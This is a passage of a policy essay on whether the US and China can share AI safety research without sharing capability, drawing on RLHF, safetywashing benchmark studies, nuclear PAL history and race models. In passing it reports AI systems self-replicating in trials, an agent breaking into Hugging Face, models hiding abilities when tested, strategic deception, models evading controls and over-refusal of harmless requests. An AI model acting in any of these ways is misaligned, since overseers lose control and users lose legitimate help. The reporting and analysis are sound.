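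In Venice in September 2024, the scientists proposed requiring developers whose models pass certain capability thresholds to make a high-confidence case that the models are safe before deploying them. They also wanted states to prepare for emergencies together, for example by registering models and agreeing on tripwires that would trigger a response. In Shanghai in July 2025, they called for red lines that countries could verify, based on both what a system can do and how inclined it is to do it.

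That September, more than 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. With less than a month left, the United States and China haven't announced any.

Red lines are hard to agree on partly because a one-sentence rule leaves many cases undefined. In December 2024, Pan Xudong and colleagues at Fudan University reported that a model from Meta had copied itself in 50 percent of trials and one from Alibaba in 90 percent, and announced that AI had crossed the self-replication red line. But the researchers had asked the models to copy themselves and given them the software tools to do it, and neither model was close to escaping human control. A government would want the rule to specify whether such an experiment counts and who decides.

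Scientists are still working on definitions and tests. In the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call for red lines clear enough to put into practice. They also ask for tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested and may hide dangerous abilities. Without such tests, a developer could honestly but wrongly report that its model was below the line, and a rival would have even less reason to believe the report.

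A threshold at which both countries must stop developing AI limits competition because the leader usually reaches it first. If the United States were six months ahead, American laboratories would stop at the threshold, and Chinese laboratories would catch up over the next six months, erasing the lead. A rule that lets developers continue once they have added safeguards would set the leader back less, but the two governments would have to agree on which safeguards were good enough.

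The line against self-improvement would be the hardest to accept. In 2026, AI company employees, including chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a statement saying that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories warn, in the text reproduced by Jack Clark, that development could accelerate beyond human ability to understand or control the systems. The Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to the post by jacquesthibs. A strict reading of the Beijing statement would therefore require both countries to give up one of their laboratories' main ambitions, though they would give up little if human approval of each training run were enough.

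### The sceptics

The political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that, by hypothesis, we can't yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, and give the example of viruses before modern medicine. They cite a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. The survey shows that concern is common among experts, but an AI system could seek power without being able to take it.

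Other sceptics accept that the danger may be real but think different problems should come first. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argues that researchers with limited resources should deal with more urgent harms. It also points to evidence that AI progress had slowed, which looks badly dated after 2026. Bengio and colleagues report that new models abruptly increased the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000 percent. The argument for dealing with urgent harms first is stronger, and the Chinese security minister's list suggests that at least one senior official in Beijing would agree with it.

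Someone could also expect AI systems to escape control but think the damage would stay local. The incidents of 2026 give this view some support, since defenders contained the OpenAI agent that got into Hugging Face. If an accident in China crippled only Chinese networks, the United States might even gain. Americans would still have reason to fear their own systems, but much less reason to give anything up for the safety of Chinese ones.

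How far the damage spreads depends on what the system can do. Defenders can cut off an agent that runs on a few rented servers. They would have much more trouble stopping one that could copy itself onto thousands of computers in many countries and find new flaws faster than people could fix the old ones. The view that the damage stays local therefore fits the agents of 2026 better than the superintelligence that Rendall and colleagues worry about.

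Finally, rivals may agree that the danger is real and still do nothing until after a disaster. The Washington–Moscow hotline followed the Cuban missile crisis, and the convention on reporting nuclear accidents followed Chernobyl. Rendall and colleagues warn that policymakers without direct experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, and that early success in controlling less capable systems could make them complacent. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (June 2026) described the contests between companies and between superpowers as two "barely controlled AI races" and saw little sign of an arms control agreement.

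Washington and Beijing started talking about AI in 2026 before any disaster had happened, so a scare can sometimes be enough to get rivals talking. But the scare over the Mythos model was about criminals and terrorists getting hold of it, and rivals can agree to keep a model from such people much more easily than they can agree to stop work on the next one.

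## Can AI safety research be shared without sharing capabilities?

The United States and China could share some AI safety research without helping each other build stronger AI. Definitions, standards and ways of checking a developer's claims are the easiest to share. Methods for training a model to behave well are much harder to share because of capability spillover: the training that makes a model safer often makes it more useful too.

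### How people's ratings improve a model

The best-documented case of capability spillover is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A language model first learns to predict the next word of text from the internet, which doesn't teach it to do what a user asks. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI used people's judgments to fix this in its model GPT-3. The training had three steps:

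1. A team of 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and the model learned to imitate them.
2. The model produced several answers to each request, and the contractors ranked them. A second model, called the reward model, learned to predict their rankings.
3. The first model practised on new requests. The reward model scored each answer, and the training made high-scoring answers more likely.

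The reward model gives each answer a number, r. The gap between two numbers determines how likely a person is to prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 0.5, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is about 82 percent. The formula doesn't separate safety from usefulness. A contractor may prefer A because it refuses to help with a crime, because it doesn't invent facts or because its code works, and each preference raises the same score.

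OpenAI's contractors preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the answer had to come from a supplied text, the trained models made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. They also produced about a quarter fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful. A country short of advanced chips would value a method that lets a small model satisfy users better than one over 100 times its size.

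The trained models got worse at some standard tests of reading and translation, a loss that researchers call an "alignment tax". OpenAI greatly reduced the loss by mixing some of the original training back in.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) found that the effect of this training on capabilities depended on the model's size. Small models did much worse on standard tests afterward, a loss known as an alignment tax, while models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better when the tests included no worked examples. The training also made models that had already been trained on computer code better at programming.

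Anthropic collected separate ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model trained mainly on one kind did much worse than chance at predicting the other. A laboratory could therefore pass on less capability by sharing only its harmlessness ratings. But the recipient could reverse those ratings and train a model to prefer harm. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) also warns that training on ratings can teach a model to favour either freedom and equality or Chinese Communist Party ideology, depending on who does the rating.

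### Which safety tests track capability

Human feedback might be an unusual case. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for the same entanglement across the field by checking whether more capable models automatically score better on safety tests. They combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests, such as mathematics and general knowledge, into one capability score per model. They weighted the tests to make the models' scores differ as much as possible, and the combined score accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in their test results.

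Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and measured how well the rankings matched. A correlation of 100 percent means the two orders are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to score worse on safety. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, and the researchers treated anything under 40 percent as low.

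| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives the kind of answers people prefer in conversation | 78.7% |
| GPQA | It answers graduate-level science questions, which researchers use to study how people could supervise stronger AI | 77.7% |
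| Discrim-Eval | It treats demographic groups alike when making decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists attempts to get past its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the answer the user wants | −66.8% |
| Biological weapons knowledge | It lacks knowledge that would help someone make such a weapon | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety tests correlated closely with capability. A company could therefore get a higher TruthfulQA score by training a bigger model and announce this as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

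The models in that study are now old, but newer work supports much of the finding. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 capability and safety tests and dropped eight that gave unreliable results or barely separated the models. Scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability than with scores on other tests of the same thing. On privacy and unsafe behaviour, more capable models did worse.

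The two studies disagree about whether bias is related to capability. Ren and colleagues found that it mostly wasn't. A question from a popular bias test suggests why studies can reach different results: "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The right answer is that we can't tell from the passage. A model might pick John because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly.

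Desai and colleagues also found an exception. Tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests and tests of whether it wrongly refuses harmless ones both measured something distinct from capability. Models that refused more of the harmful requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones. Teaching a rival's model to refuse more would probably not make it more capable, but teaching it to refuse only harmful requests would make it more useful.

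The way a safety test is scored can change how closely its results track general knowledge. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, a test in which a model reads records of what AI agents did and decides which were unsafe. Under the usual scoring rule, the results had a 76 percent correlation with those of a general knowledge test. When they counted only how often a model recognised safe records as safe, the correlation fell to 16 percent. The usual rule was also easy to exploit, since a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 real models.

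Small samples can also mislead. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −64 percent between two safety tests across seven models, which suggested a strong trade-off, but the correlation was 2 percent across 18 models. The "around half" figure in *Safetywashing* therefore depends on which tests, models and scoring rules the researchers chose, though the broader point that many safety tests partly measure capability has held up.

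### From correlation to spillover

These correlations are only indirect evidence about sharing research. They show that more capable models often score higher on safety, but a government deciding what to share needs to know whether a method that improves safety also improves capability. TruthfulQA scores, for example, correlate closely with capability, yet giving a rival the benchmark's 817 questions would do very little to improve the rival's models.

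A more direct test is to train the same model with and without a safety method and compare the results. Suppose method A raises the share of harmful requests a model refuses from 60 to 90 percent and leaves its mathematics score at 70. Method B raises the model's truthfulness from 60 to 75 percent and its mathematics score from 70 to 78. Of the two, only method B would also improve a rival's mathematics score if shared.

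Ren and colleagues warn that researchers have often agreed to hold the model constant this way and then stopped. A US–China agreement could make the comparison a condition for sharing a method. The comparison would still miss some spillover, because mathematics tests don't measure whether a system has become reliable enough for an army to use.

No test can fully separate a dangerous ability from a useful one. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of chemistry, where the ability that makes a model a good tutor can also help someone do harm. Whether the model is safe depends partly on who uses it, and a government that shares a research method can't control that.

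### Four risks, four kinds of work

Bucknall and colleagues offer the most systematic answer to which research rivals could share. They start from four things that a government might fear:

- Joint work could advance the world frontier, making dangerous AI more capable everywhere. A state that wanted those gains for itself would lose its exclusive hold on them.
- Cooperation could help the rival more, for instance by giving it knowledge or computing power that it lacked. This is the problem of relative gains applied to research.
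- The work could expose secrets about other technology. Estimating what an AI hacker could do to a country's power grid, for example, requires detailed knowledge of the grid.
- Sharing could give an opening for sabotage. A partner might hide a backdoor in a joint tool or use computers supplied for safety experiments to build something harmful.

They then judge how serious each risk would be in four areas of technical work.

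| Area | Advancing the frontier | Helping the rival more | Exposing secrets | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

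Verification methods can be shared with relatively little risk of sharing capabilities because verification only confirms a claim already made. Negotiators can also limit in advance what an inspector learns. The Open Skies Treaty did this for surveillance flights by allowing only certified sensors with an agreed resolution.

The main dangers in verification come from the equipment. Designing a device to monitor AI chips may require deep knowledge of the chips, and a partner could build in a flaw that later lets it cheat while appearing to comply. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. Public development also helps because neither government would trust a device that only the other side understood.

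Protocols are written procedures, such as the steps a company should follow to assess a model before releasing it. Sharing them carries the least risk of revealing capabilities because they mostly record what both sides already know. The remaining risk is commercial and political, since states and companies sometimes use international standards to favour their own products.

Infrastructure is harder to share without sharing capabilities because it has so many uses. A cluster of chips bought for safety experiments can also train other models. Software for running tests is less sensitive, and Britain's AI Safety Institute has already released its testing software, Inspect.

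Evaluations raise a different problem, because the techniques testers use to find the most a model can do also work outside the test. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" improved its results on many tasks, and some reasoning models now have that instruction built in. A government that taught its rival such techniques to test for danger would also be helping it get more from its own models.

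### How much weight the ratings can bear

The table records the judgment of 22 experts, who did not measure any of the risks. They all worked at Western institutions, and a Chinese group might have worried more about American surveillance through shared equipment. None of the ratings is higher than moderate, so the differences between the areas are modest.

Verification and protocols also rate well partly because Bucknall and colleagues assume that negotiators will leave out the sensitive parts. That is reasonable for a careful agreement, but evaluations could also get a better rating if they were assumed to test only for bias or false statements.

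Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that their framework also doesn't measure benefits. A shared glossary of AI terms would be very safe to exchange but might not prevent any accidents. A reliable method for controlling advanced AI could be worth sharing even if it had a large spillover. A ranking of risks isn't enough to decide whether a leading country should take that risk.

The framework's four areas also leave out the hardest case, which is research on how to train safer models or on what happens inside a model.

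The 2026 Singapore Consensus lists similar subjects as "areas of mutual interest", research and information that competitors could share with little to lose. Its examples include some verification methods, risk-management standards, risk thresholds and evaluations. It compares this sharing to the way Boeing and Airbus exchange safety information while competing to sell aircraft. The comparison fits incident reports better than training methods, because an aircraft manufacturer can explain why a part failed without helping its competitor build a faster plane.

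The Consensus cites Bucknall and colleagues for the idea, and some of the same people worked on both documents, so it doesn't independently confirm the ratings. But its contributors included staff from Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so support for the idea extends beyond Western researchers. They reached agreement partly by excluding sensitive intellectual property, and a company would count its best training methods as sensitive.

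### What rivals could put on the table

Together, the four risks and RAND's warnings about technology with both safe and dangerous uses give a rough ranking of the items from safest to riskiest.

| Item | Main danger in sharing it | What rivals could reasonably share |
|---|---|---|
| Incident definitions | Almost none | Everything |
| Standards for protecting weights | Revealing the defences of a particular company | General requirements |
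| Test methods | Teaching the rival to get more from its models | Methods for ordinary behaviour, such as false statements |
| Interpretability tools | Discoveries that lead to more efficient models | Older tools, case by case |
| Training methods | A direct gain in usefulness | Methods that remove a dangerous skill |
| Weapons-related test questions | Showing what a weapon-maker needs to know | Results, but not the questions |

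Incident definitions would also fill a gap in the US–China warning channel. China may have more to teach about incident reporting. RAND noted in January 2025 that all three of China's existing AI regulations required some form of it, while American policymakers were still discussing how to do it.

The two countries would start with some agreement about AI risks. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 American and Chinese documents from governments and companies and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. However, the documents were collected in April 2024, and one of the most important American ones, an order by President Biden, has since been rescinded. Agreeing on broad categories is also easier than agreeing on whether a particular failure was serious enough to report.

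A standard for protecting model weights might require that no employee be able to copy a model alone, without specifying how a company enforces the rule. Bucknall and colleagues point to encryption, where countries agreed on international standards but kept their own ways of meeting them. Intelligence agencies might object even if no capabilities spilled over, because better protection would make the rival's models harder to steal.

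Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, could help developers catch a model that misleads them. But RAND says that discoveries in this field have in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, which help developers with few chips but don't make models safer. Nobody can easily predict which discoveries will do that. A tool for examining models is probably safer to share than a company's findings from using it on an unreleased frontier model, because those findings describe how the model works.

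The risk of sharing a training method depends on what the method changes. Sharing methods that use human feedback to improve answers in general would help a rival's capabilities most. Filtering material on biological weapons out of the training data removes knowledge instead, and in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, small models lost little general ability as a result. A rival that adopted this method would gain almost nothing in capabilities. The Singapore Consensus recommends sharing such filters, although a weapon-maker could use a very precise filter to identify which material matters. To avoid this, each country could keep its list of filtered material to itself and share only its filtering method.

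Weapons-related test questions are dangerous because developers can also use them to train models. In one step of training from human feedback, a model learns to produce answers that earn a high score. A set of tasks that tests how well a model breaks into computers also produces a score, which a developer could use to train the model to hack better. RAND gives cyberattack tests as its example of safety research that somebody could repurpose.

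Two governments could still compare results without exchanging questions. Bucknall and colleagues cite early demonstrations of secure computing environments that keep test data private. In principle, American officials could run secret questions on a Chinese model inside such an environment, without China seeing the questions or the Americans seeing the weights. Both sides would have to trust the equipment, which again raises the risk of hidden backdoors.

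### Scientists who already write together

Researchers share some work without any agreement between their governments. China overtook Britain in 2017 as the country whose researchers most often write AI safety papers with Americans, and Bucknall and colleagues report that it has stayed in first place.

The trend in AI research as a whole looks less cooperative. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) covers almost two million AI papers. The number of joint US–China papers rose between 2000 and 2021, but it fell increasingly short of what the two countries' overall output would predict. Citations between them followed the same pattern.

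A hypothetical example shows how both trends can occur together. Suppose that in one year, random pairing among the world's researchers would produce 100 joint papers between the two countries, but they write 60. Twenty years later, random pairing would produce 1,000, but they write 400. They write more than six times as many papers together as before, but the shortfall has grown from 40 to 600.

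The data on joint papers stop in 2021, before the American chip controls, and don't separate safety from other AI research. They also can't show whether the partners shared anything they didn't publish. An older case suggests how much can come from working in a rival's country. In 2015 a team at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced AI. Bucknall and colleagues cite it as an example of the global effect of American investment in Chinese AI. It was capability research, so it is weak evidence about spillover from safety work, but it shows that knowledge doesn't flow only from the United States to China.

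### Isn't most of it published anyway?

If Chinese scientists can already read American safety research, the United States loses nothing by discussing it with them. The history of training models with human feedback supports this argument. OpenAI described its three-step method in a public paper in 2022. Anthropic went further that year, releasing its helpfulness ratings and saying it hoped others would do the same. Any capability benefits from that work reached Chinese laboratories long before the two governments began their current dialogue.

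A rule against discussing published papers and open software would deprive scientists of a useful exchange without protecting any secret. But a paper rarely contains everything a laboratory knows. A team that wants to reproduce a method may also need the code, the instructions given to the people who rated the model's answers, and a list of what didn't work. A visiting researcher could save the team weeks of work by explaining these details in an afternoon.

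The risk of sharing a method also depends on how new it is. RAND accepts that China's researchers would probably find most of the same results on their own, but argues that a lead of even a few months could be important, especially if AI progress speeds up. The American lead is three to nine months, so a new method that saves a Chinese laboratory two months could remove a large part of it, whereas a method that has been public for four years could not.

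If two governments exchange only public material, neither gives much away, but neither learns much about the other's newest systems. The most useful safety information may be an unpublished account of how a frontier model got around its controls, and that account could also reveal what the model can do. The model's developer could remove the technical details and describe only the type of failure and the safeguard that missed it. A rival developer would then know what to test for, but would have to build the test itself.

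## Should the leading country give its alignment advances to a trailing rival?

The leading country should generally share a safety method if its rival will deploy the AI anyway, because the method then reduces an existing danger. It should be more careful if the rival is holding back a system because it can't control it, since help with control could lead the rival to deploy it. The United States, which currently leads, made a similar decision in 1962 when it told the Soviet Union how it was locking its nuclear weapons.

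### A lock worth telling the enemy about

The lock was a coded device called a permissive action link, or PAL. *What is a PAL?* lists the people it guards against, including terrorists with a stolen bomb, "insane American military officers" and allies who might have their own plans for the weapon. According to a weapons designer quoted in the paper, a PAL is extremely difficult to bypass.

President Kennedy worried about the nuclear weapons that the United States was stationing with its NATO allies. He and his national security adviser stopped sending more to Europe until there were plans to fit the weapons with locks, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. On 6 June 1962, in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*, Kennedy decided to buy locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those meant for American troops.

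Six months later, John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the locks in a public speech at the University of Michigan. He wanted the Soviets to hear about them and install their own. American scientists also raised the subject with Soviet colleagues at the Pugwash conferences, a series of unofficial meetings on nuclear danger. McNaughton's speech came only two months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, so the disclosure can't have depended on much trust between the governments.

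The design of early permissive action links (PALs), the locks on nuclear weapons, was fairly safe to disclose. Early PALs were simple switches that opened with a short numerical code, and knowing how such a switch works doesn't reveal the code. Bucknall and colleagues write that the United States shared basic designs, which it could explain without compromising sensitive information about its weapons. A lock also doesn't make a bomb more powerful or a missile more accurate. Americans would benefit if the Soviets used one, because a missile fired by a rogue Soviet officer would probably be aimed at the United States.

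The Soviet Union later put coded locks on its weapons, but it's unclear how much the American disclosure influenced that decision. Soviet leaders had their own reasons to fear disloyal officers, and they already stored many warheads away from the forces that would fire them. Still, the United States gave up so little by disclosing that even a small effect would have justified it.

### Why China and Pakistan didn't get the same help

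The political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares the Soviet case with later American dealings with Russia, China and Pakistan in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). Ding argues that a country must want to help its rival and the technology must also be easy to pass on. An official could explain an early PAL in a speech, but later ones sat deep inside the warhead and worked with its electronics. Explaining one of those requires long conversations between specialists about details that nobody has written down, and any of those conversations could reveal how the weapon works. The specialists therefore need enough experience of each other to know what they can safely ask and answer.

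American and Russian specialists had experience working together by the 1990s. In 1988 they measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, and after the Cold War they exchanged information on keeping warheads safe and secure.

China asked about PALs in the 1990s, but the Clinton administration refused because it feared revealing too much about American warheads. The two countries' weapons laboratories had only recently started working together. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes China as a latecomer to nuclear science and security that was eager to learn. The laboratory contacts collapsed around 1999, when a congressional committee accused China of stealing warhead designs. Cooperation later recovered enough for the two countries to open a nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016. NTI (2026), an American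 non-profit that works on nuclear security, reports that strategic competition has since derailed the official contacts, though experts from both countries still meet at the centre.

After 2001, the United States gave Pakistan training and equipment to protect its nuclear weapons, but not permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks that prevent unauthorized use. American officials saw legal obstacles, and Pakistani officials suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden way to disable their weapons. According to RAND, American policymakers also feared that better locks would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness, which could increase the overall risk.

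RAND concludes that American and Chinese AI specialists should get to know each other now, so that their governments can cooperate later if they choose. This is sensible and takes little effort. But RAND's four cases can't show that complexity made the difference, because China's case also involved a spying scandal and Pakistan's also involved a legal problem.

Ding's distinction matches one in *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, which recommends discussing safeguards outside a model, such as content filters and limits on what an AI agent can do, while keeping secret anything that involves the model's inner workings. A filter is like an early PAL because one side can describe it without describing what it protects. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the filter, so the safeguards that are easiest to share would do the least for the many leading Chinese models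 that are open-weight.

### What the leader gains by helping

According to the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), the United States has a national security interest in AI safety even if it doesn't trust China, share frontier models or slow its own development. A runaway Chinese agent could damage American networks, and the agent's developers would have worse tools for preventing this if the United States kept its safety advances secret.

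*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) can be used to estimate the possible benefit. In its model, safety knowledge builds up over time and reduces the danger from every later system. At full speed, going from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. With Gan's numbers, a country that started with an extra six months of safety knowledge would face about 40 percent less danger at each step. Its chance of catastrophe would fall to about 56 percent if it went no faster. The 75 percent comes from an illustrative scenario, so the size of the improvement is more informative than either total.

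Chinese researchers already know about some of the problems that American methods might help with. According to the *Foreign Affairs* essay, the Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 language models in July 2025 and found biological and chemical risks in most of them and warning signs of strategic deception in several. If an American laboratory found a reliable fix for that deception and kept it secret, Chinese companies might go on releasing models that have the problem.

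A trailing rival may also be more tempted to take risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people playing a simplified AI race chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, and that they also responded to their opponent's last move. Governments may behave differently from experimental subjects, but the result supports sharing alignment methods that take little time and barely reduce performance, because a country trying to catch up is unlikely to use methods that slow it down.

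The leading country may also learn about its rival from safety talks. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites former American officials who say such talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This is a good argument to make for the talks in Washington, but it also gives Beijing a reason to disclose less in them.

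### What a rival could do with obedient AI

The users of a well-aligned AI system may be generals or secret police. A commander who can't trust a drone swarm to stop when told will probably keep it away from his own troops. Once it obeys reliably, he can use it in an attack. A ministry could also give more work to a surveillance system that no longer invented evidence or ignored instructions.

RAND compares safety technology to "seatbelts and brakes" that might let Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously". It describes three ways this could hurt the United States. China could become a stronger competitor. It could put somewhat safer but still unreliable AI into its armed forces, where a mistake might start a crisis. Or it could rely on AI in more places where a failure would spread beyond its borders.

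Sharing could also shorten the American lead by improving the rival's capabilities, though the United States can limit this by choosing what to share. It has less control over how the rival acts if the shared method works and the rival stops worrying about misalignment.

A rival can also be persuaded to be more careful without being given technical help. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited. The *Foreign Affairs* essay describes how foreign criticism, and encouragement from international bodies, helped push China to tighten its rules on human gene editing. This worked partly because few people in Beijing thought that editing babies' genes would give China an advantage over its rivals.

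### Risk compensation

Risk compensation usually cancels only part of a safety gain. A driver wearing a seatbelt may go a little faster but is still safer overall. In a race to build AI, competition gives developers an extra reason to use a safety gain to move faster or build more powerful systems.

Robert Trager, a political scientist at Oxford, and four co-authors built a model of this trade-off, which Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains. In the model, each level of safety limits the performance a developer can achieve. A safety breakthrough makes a system with any given performance safer. The developer can keep the same performance and gain the extra safety, or choose a more powerful and riskier system than it would have dared to build before. A more powerful system is more likely to win the competition. If every developer chooses more power,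 competition can wipe out the entire benefit of the breakthrough.

Oddly, the model implies that a leader should be more willing to give a modest safety improvement to a reckless rival than to a cautious one. A reckless developer may already be building the most powerful system it can. If so, it can't easily trade the added safety for more power, and any safety improvement reduces risk. A cautious developer has been holding back, and a small improvement may persuade it to build a more powerful system.

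*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, applies similar reasoning to states. It models two countries competing to be the first to use a risky technology. Each country learns more over time, so the one behind may catch up. In every period, a country can wait, use a safer version, or use a more capable version that is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both countries.

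The outcome depends on how much each country would hate to see the other win, which Stafford and colleagues call enmity. More enmity never makes a disaster less likely. But safety improvements are more likely to reduce the total risk when enmity is high, because a determined rival is already inclined to use the dangerous version. When enmity is low, a small safety improvement may only make a cautious country more willing to take risks.

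The model also suggests that helping a rival catch up could either raise or lower the shared risk. Stafford and colleagues compare the competitors to runners. One who is hopelessly far behind gives up, while one within reach of the leader may cut a corner. If enmity is high and the trailing country is capable, letting it draw level reduces the risk. If enmity is moderate, the risk is lower when the trailing country stays behind. China is certainly close enough to the United States that it might cut corners on safety. It's harder to say whether American and Chinese leaders dislike the thought of losing enough for the high-enmity result to apply.

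Stafford and colleagues say that safety investments can sometimes increase total risk, but Modeling Cooperation says of Trager's related model that this result needs restrictive assumptions and is highly unlikely in practice. Sharing safety research is therefore more likely to lose some of its benefit than to increase total risk. *Information in risky technology races*, which summarises another model Trager worked on, finds cases where safety knowledge should go to the leader instead of the laggard, and warns against relying too heavily on any one model.

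Kennedy stopped sending nuclear weapons to Europe until there were plans to fit them with locks, known as PALs. The American stockpile there then grew to about 7,000 by the end of the 1960s. The locks made each weapon harder to misuse, but they also removed an objection to having so many.

### A break-even calculation

An example shows how much depends on the rival's reaction. Suppose a rival has a 40 percent chance of deploying a new AI system that would have a 10 percent chance of failing disastrously if deployed. The leader then shares an alignment method that halves the chance of failure but makes deployment more likely.

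| | Without sharing | With sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the rival deploys the system | 40% | 70% |
| Chance that a deployed system fails | 10% | 5% |
| Total chance of a failure | 4% | 3.5% |
| Chance that the rival has a working system | 36% | 66.5% |

Sharing reduces the total risk only from 4 to 3.5 percent, even though it halves the system's failure risk. If the chance of deployment rose to 80 percent, the total risk would be back at 4 percent, and above an 80 percent chance, sharing would increase the total risk. In general, halving the failure risk doesn't reduce the total risk if it also doubles the chance of deployment. A method that cut the failure risk by 40 percent, as six months of safety knowledge does in Gan's model, would break even at a deployment chance of about 67 percent.

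The bottom row matters to a government that also fears a working AI system in its rival's hands. Sharing lowers the risk of failure by half a percentage point but makes the leader 30.5 percentage points more likely to face a working rival system. If the leader thinks that outcome is more than about a sixtieth as bad as a disastrous failure, it should refuse to share.

Now suppose that the rival's chance of deploying stays at 40 percent. Sharing cuts the total risk of failure to 2 percent and raises the chance of a working rival system only to 38 percent. The leader should then share unless it thinks a working rival system is at least as bad as a disaster.

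American officials would therefore need to know whether faults are keeping the rival from deploying a system. If Chinese companies already sell an AI agent despite its known faults, fixing them probably won't greatly change how many people use it. But the Chinese military might be keeping an autonomous weapon in storage because it sometimes attacks the wrong side, and a fix could then lead the military to deploy it. Intelligence agencies might be able to tell these cases apart, although they would be guessing about a decision that Chinese leaders may not have made.

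### Four ways to share

| Way of sharing | What the rival receives | Effect on deployment | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open publication | A method that anyone can read | Hard to predict | No way to exclude particular users |
| Selected methods | Help with a particular fault | Small if the system is already in use | Experts may reveal more than they planned |
| Joint testing | Evidence about where models fail | Could delay or encourage it | Tests can expose both sides' secrets |
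| Help after an incident | What it needs to stop or repair a system | Small, unless promised in advance | May come too late |

Publishing safety research openly requires no negotiation, and some American companies already do it. It also lets Chinese scientists criticise and improve the methods. Gan finds that publishing capability research could slow a race between companies. In Gan's model, racing companies take 18 months to reach the most advanced AI, compared with 69 months under a common rule on how much computing power goes into capability research. If each company published its capability findings immediately, all would slow to the 69-month pace, because none could get ahead. Publishing only safety methods wouldn't have this effect, because every company would still gain from finishing first. Gan also points out that published findings reach foreign rivals, so a government might object.

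If the leader shares only selected methods, it can choose one that fixes a system the rival already uses. It also needs a suitable recipient. The *Foreign Affairs* essay suggests involving the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that includes Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Lab. Its members are close to the government and have the technical knowledge that Ding thinks complex transfers require.

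Joint testing has been difficult to arrange even between American companies. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. A Chinese and an American laboratory would have the same commercial worries and would also have to deal with two suspicious governments. They could start with models that anyone can already download, since neither side would have to hand anything over. A company might delay a release after a bad result, or decide after a good one that no delay was necessary.

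Help after an incident has the least effect on deployment, because the rival has already deployed the system. Promising help in advance is riskier. Stafford and colleagues distinguish risk compensation from moral hazard, where someone takes more risk because another party will bear the harm. If Chinese officials expected American engineers to help clean up after a failure, they might do less to prevent one. The two governments could agree on how to ask for help without promising to give it.

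For these reasons, the United States could reasonably publish simple safeguards, offer selected repairs for systems already in use, and help in an emergency. It should keep new methods for controlling weapons to itself.

### Could the gift be a trap?

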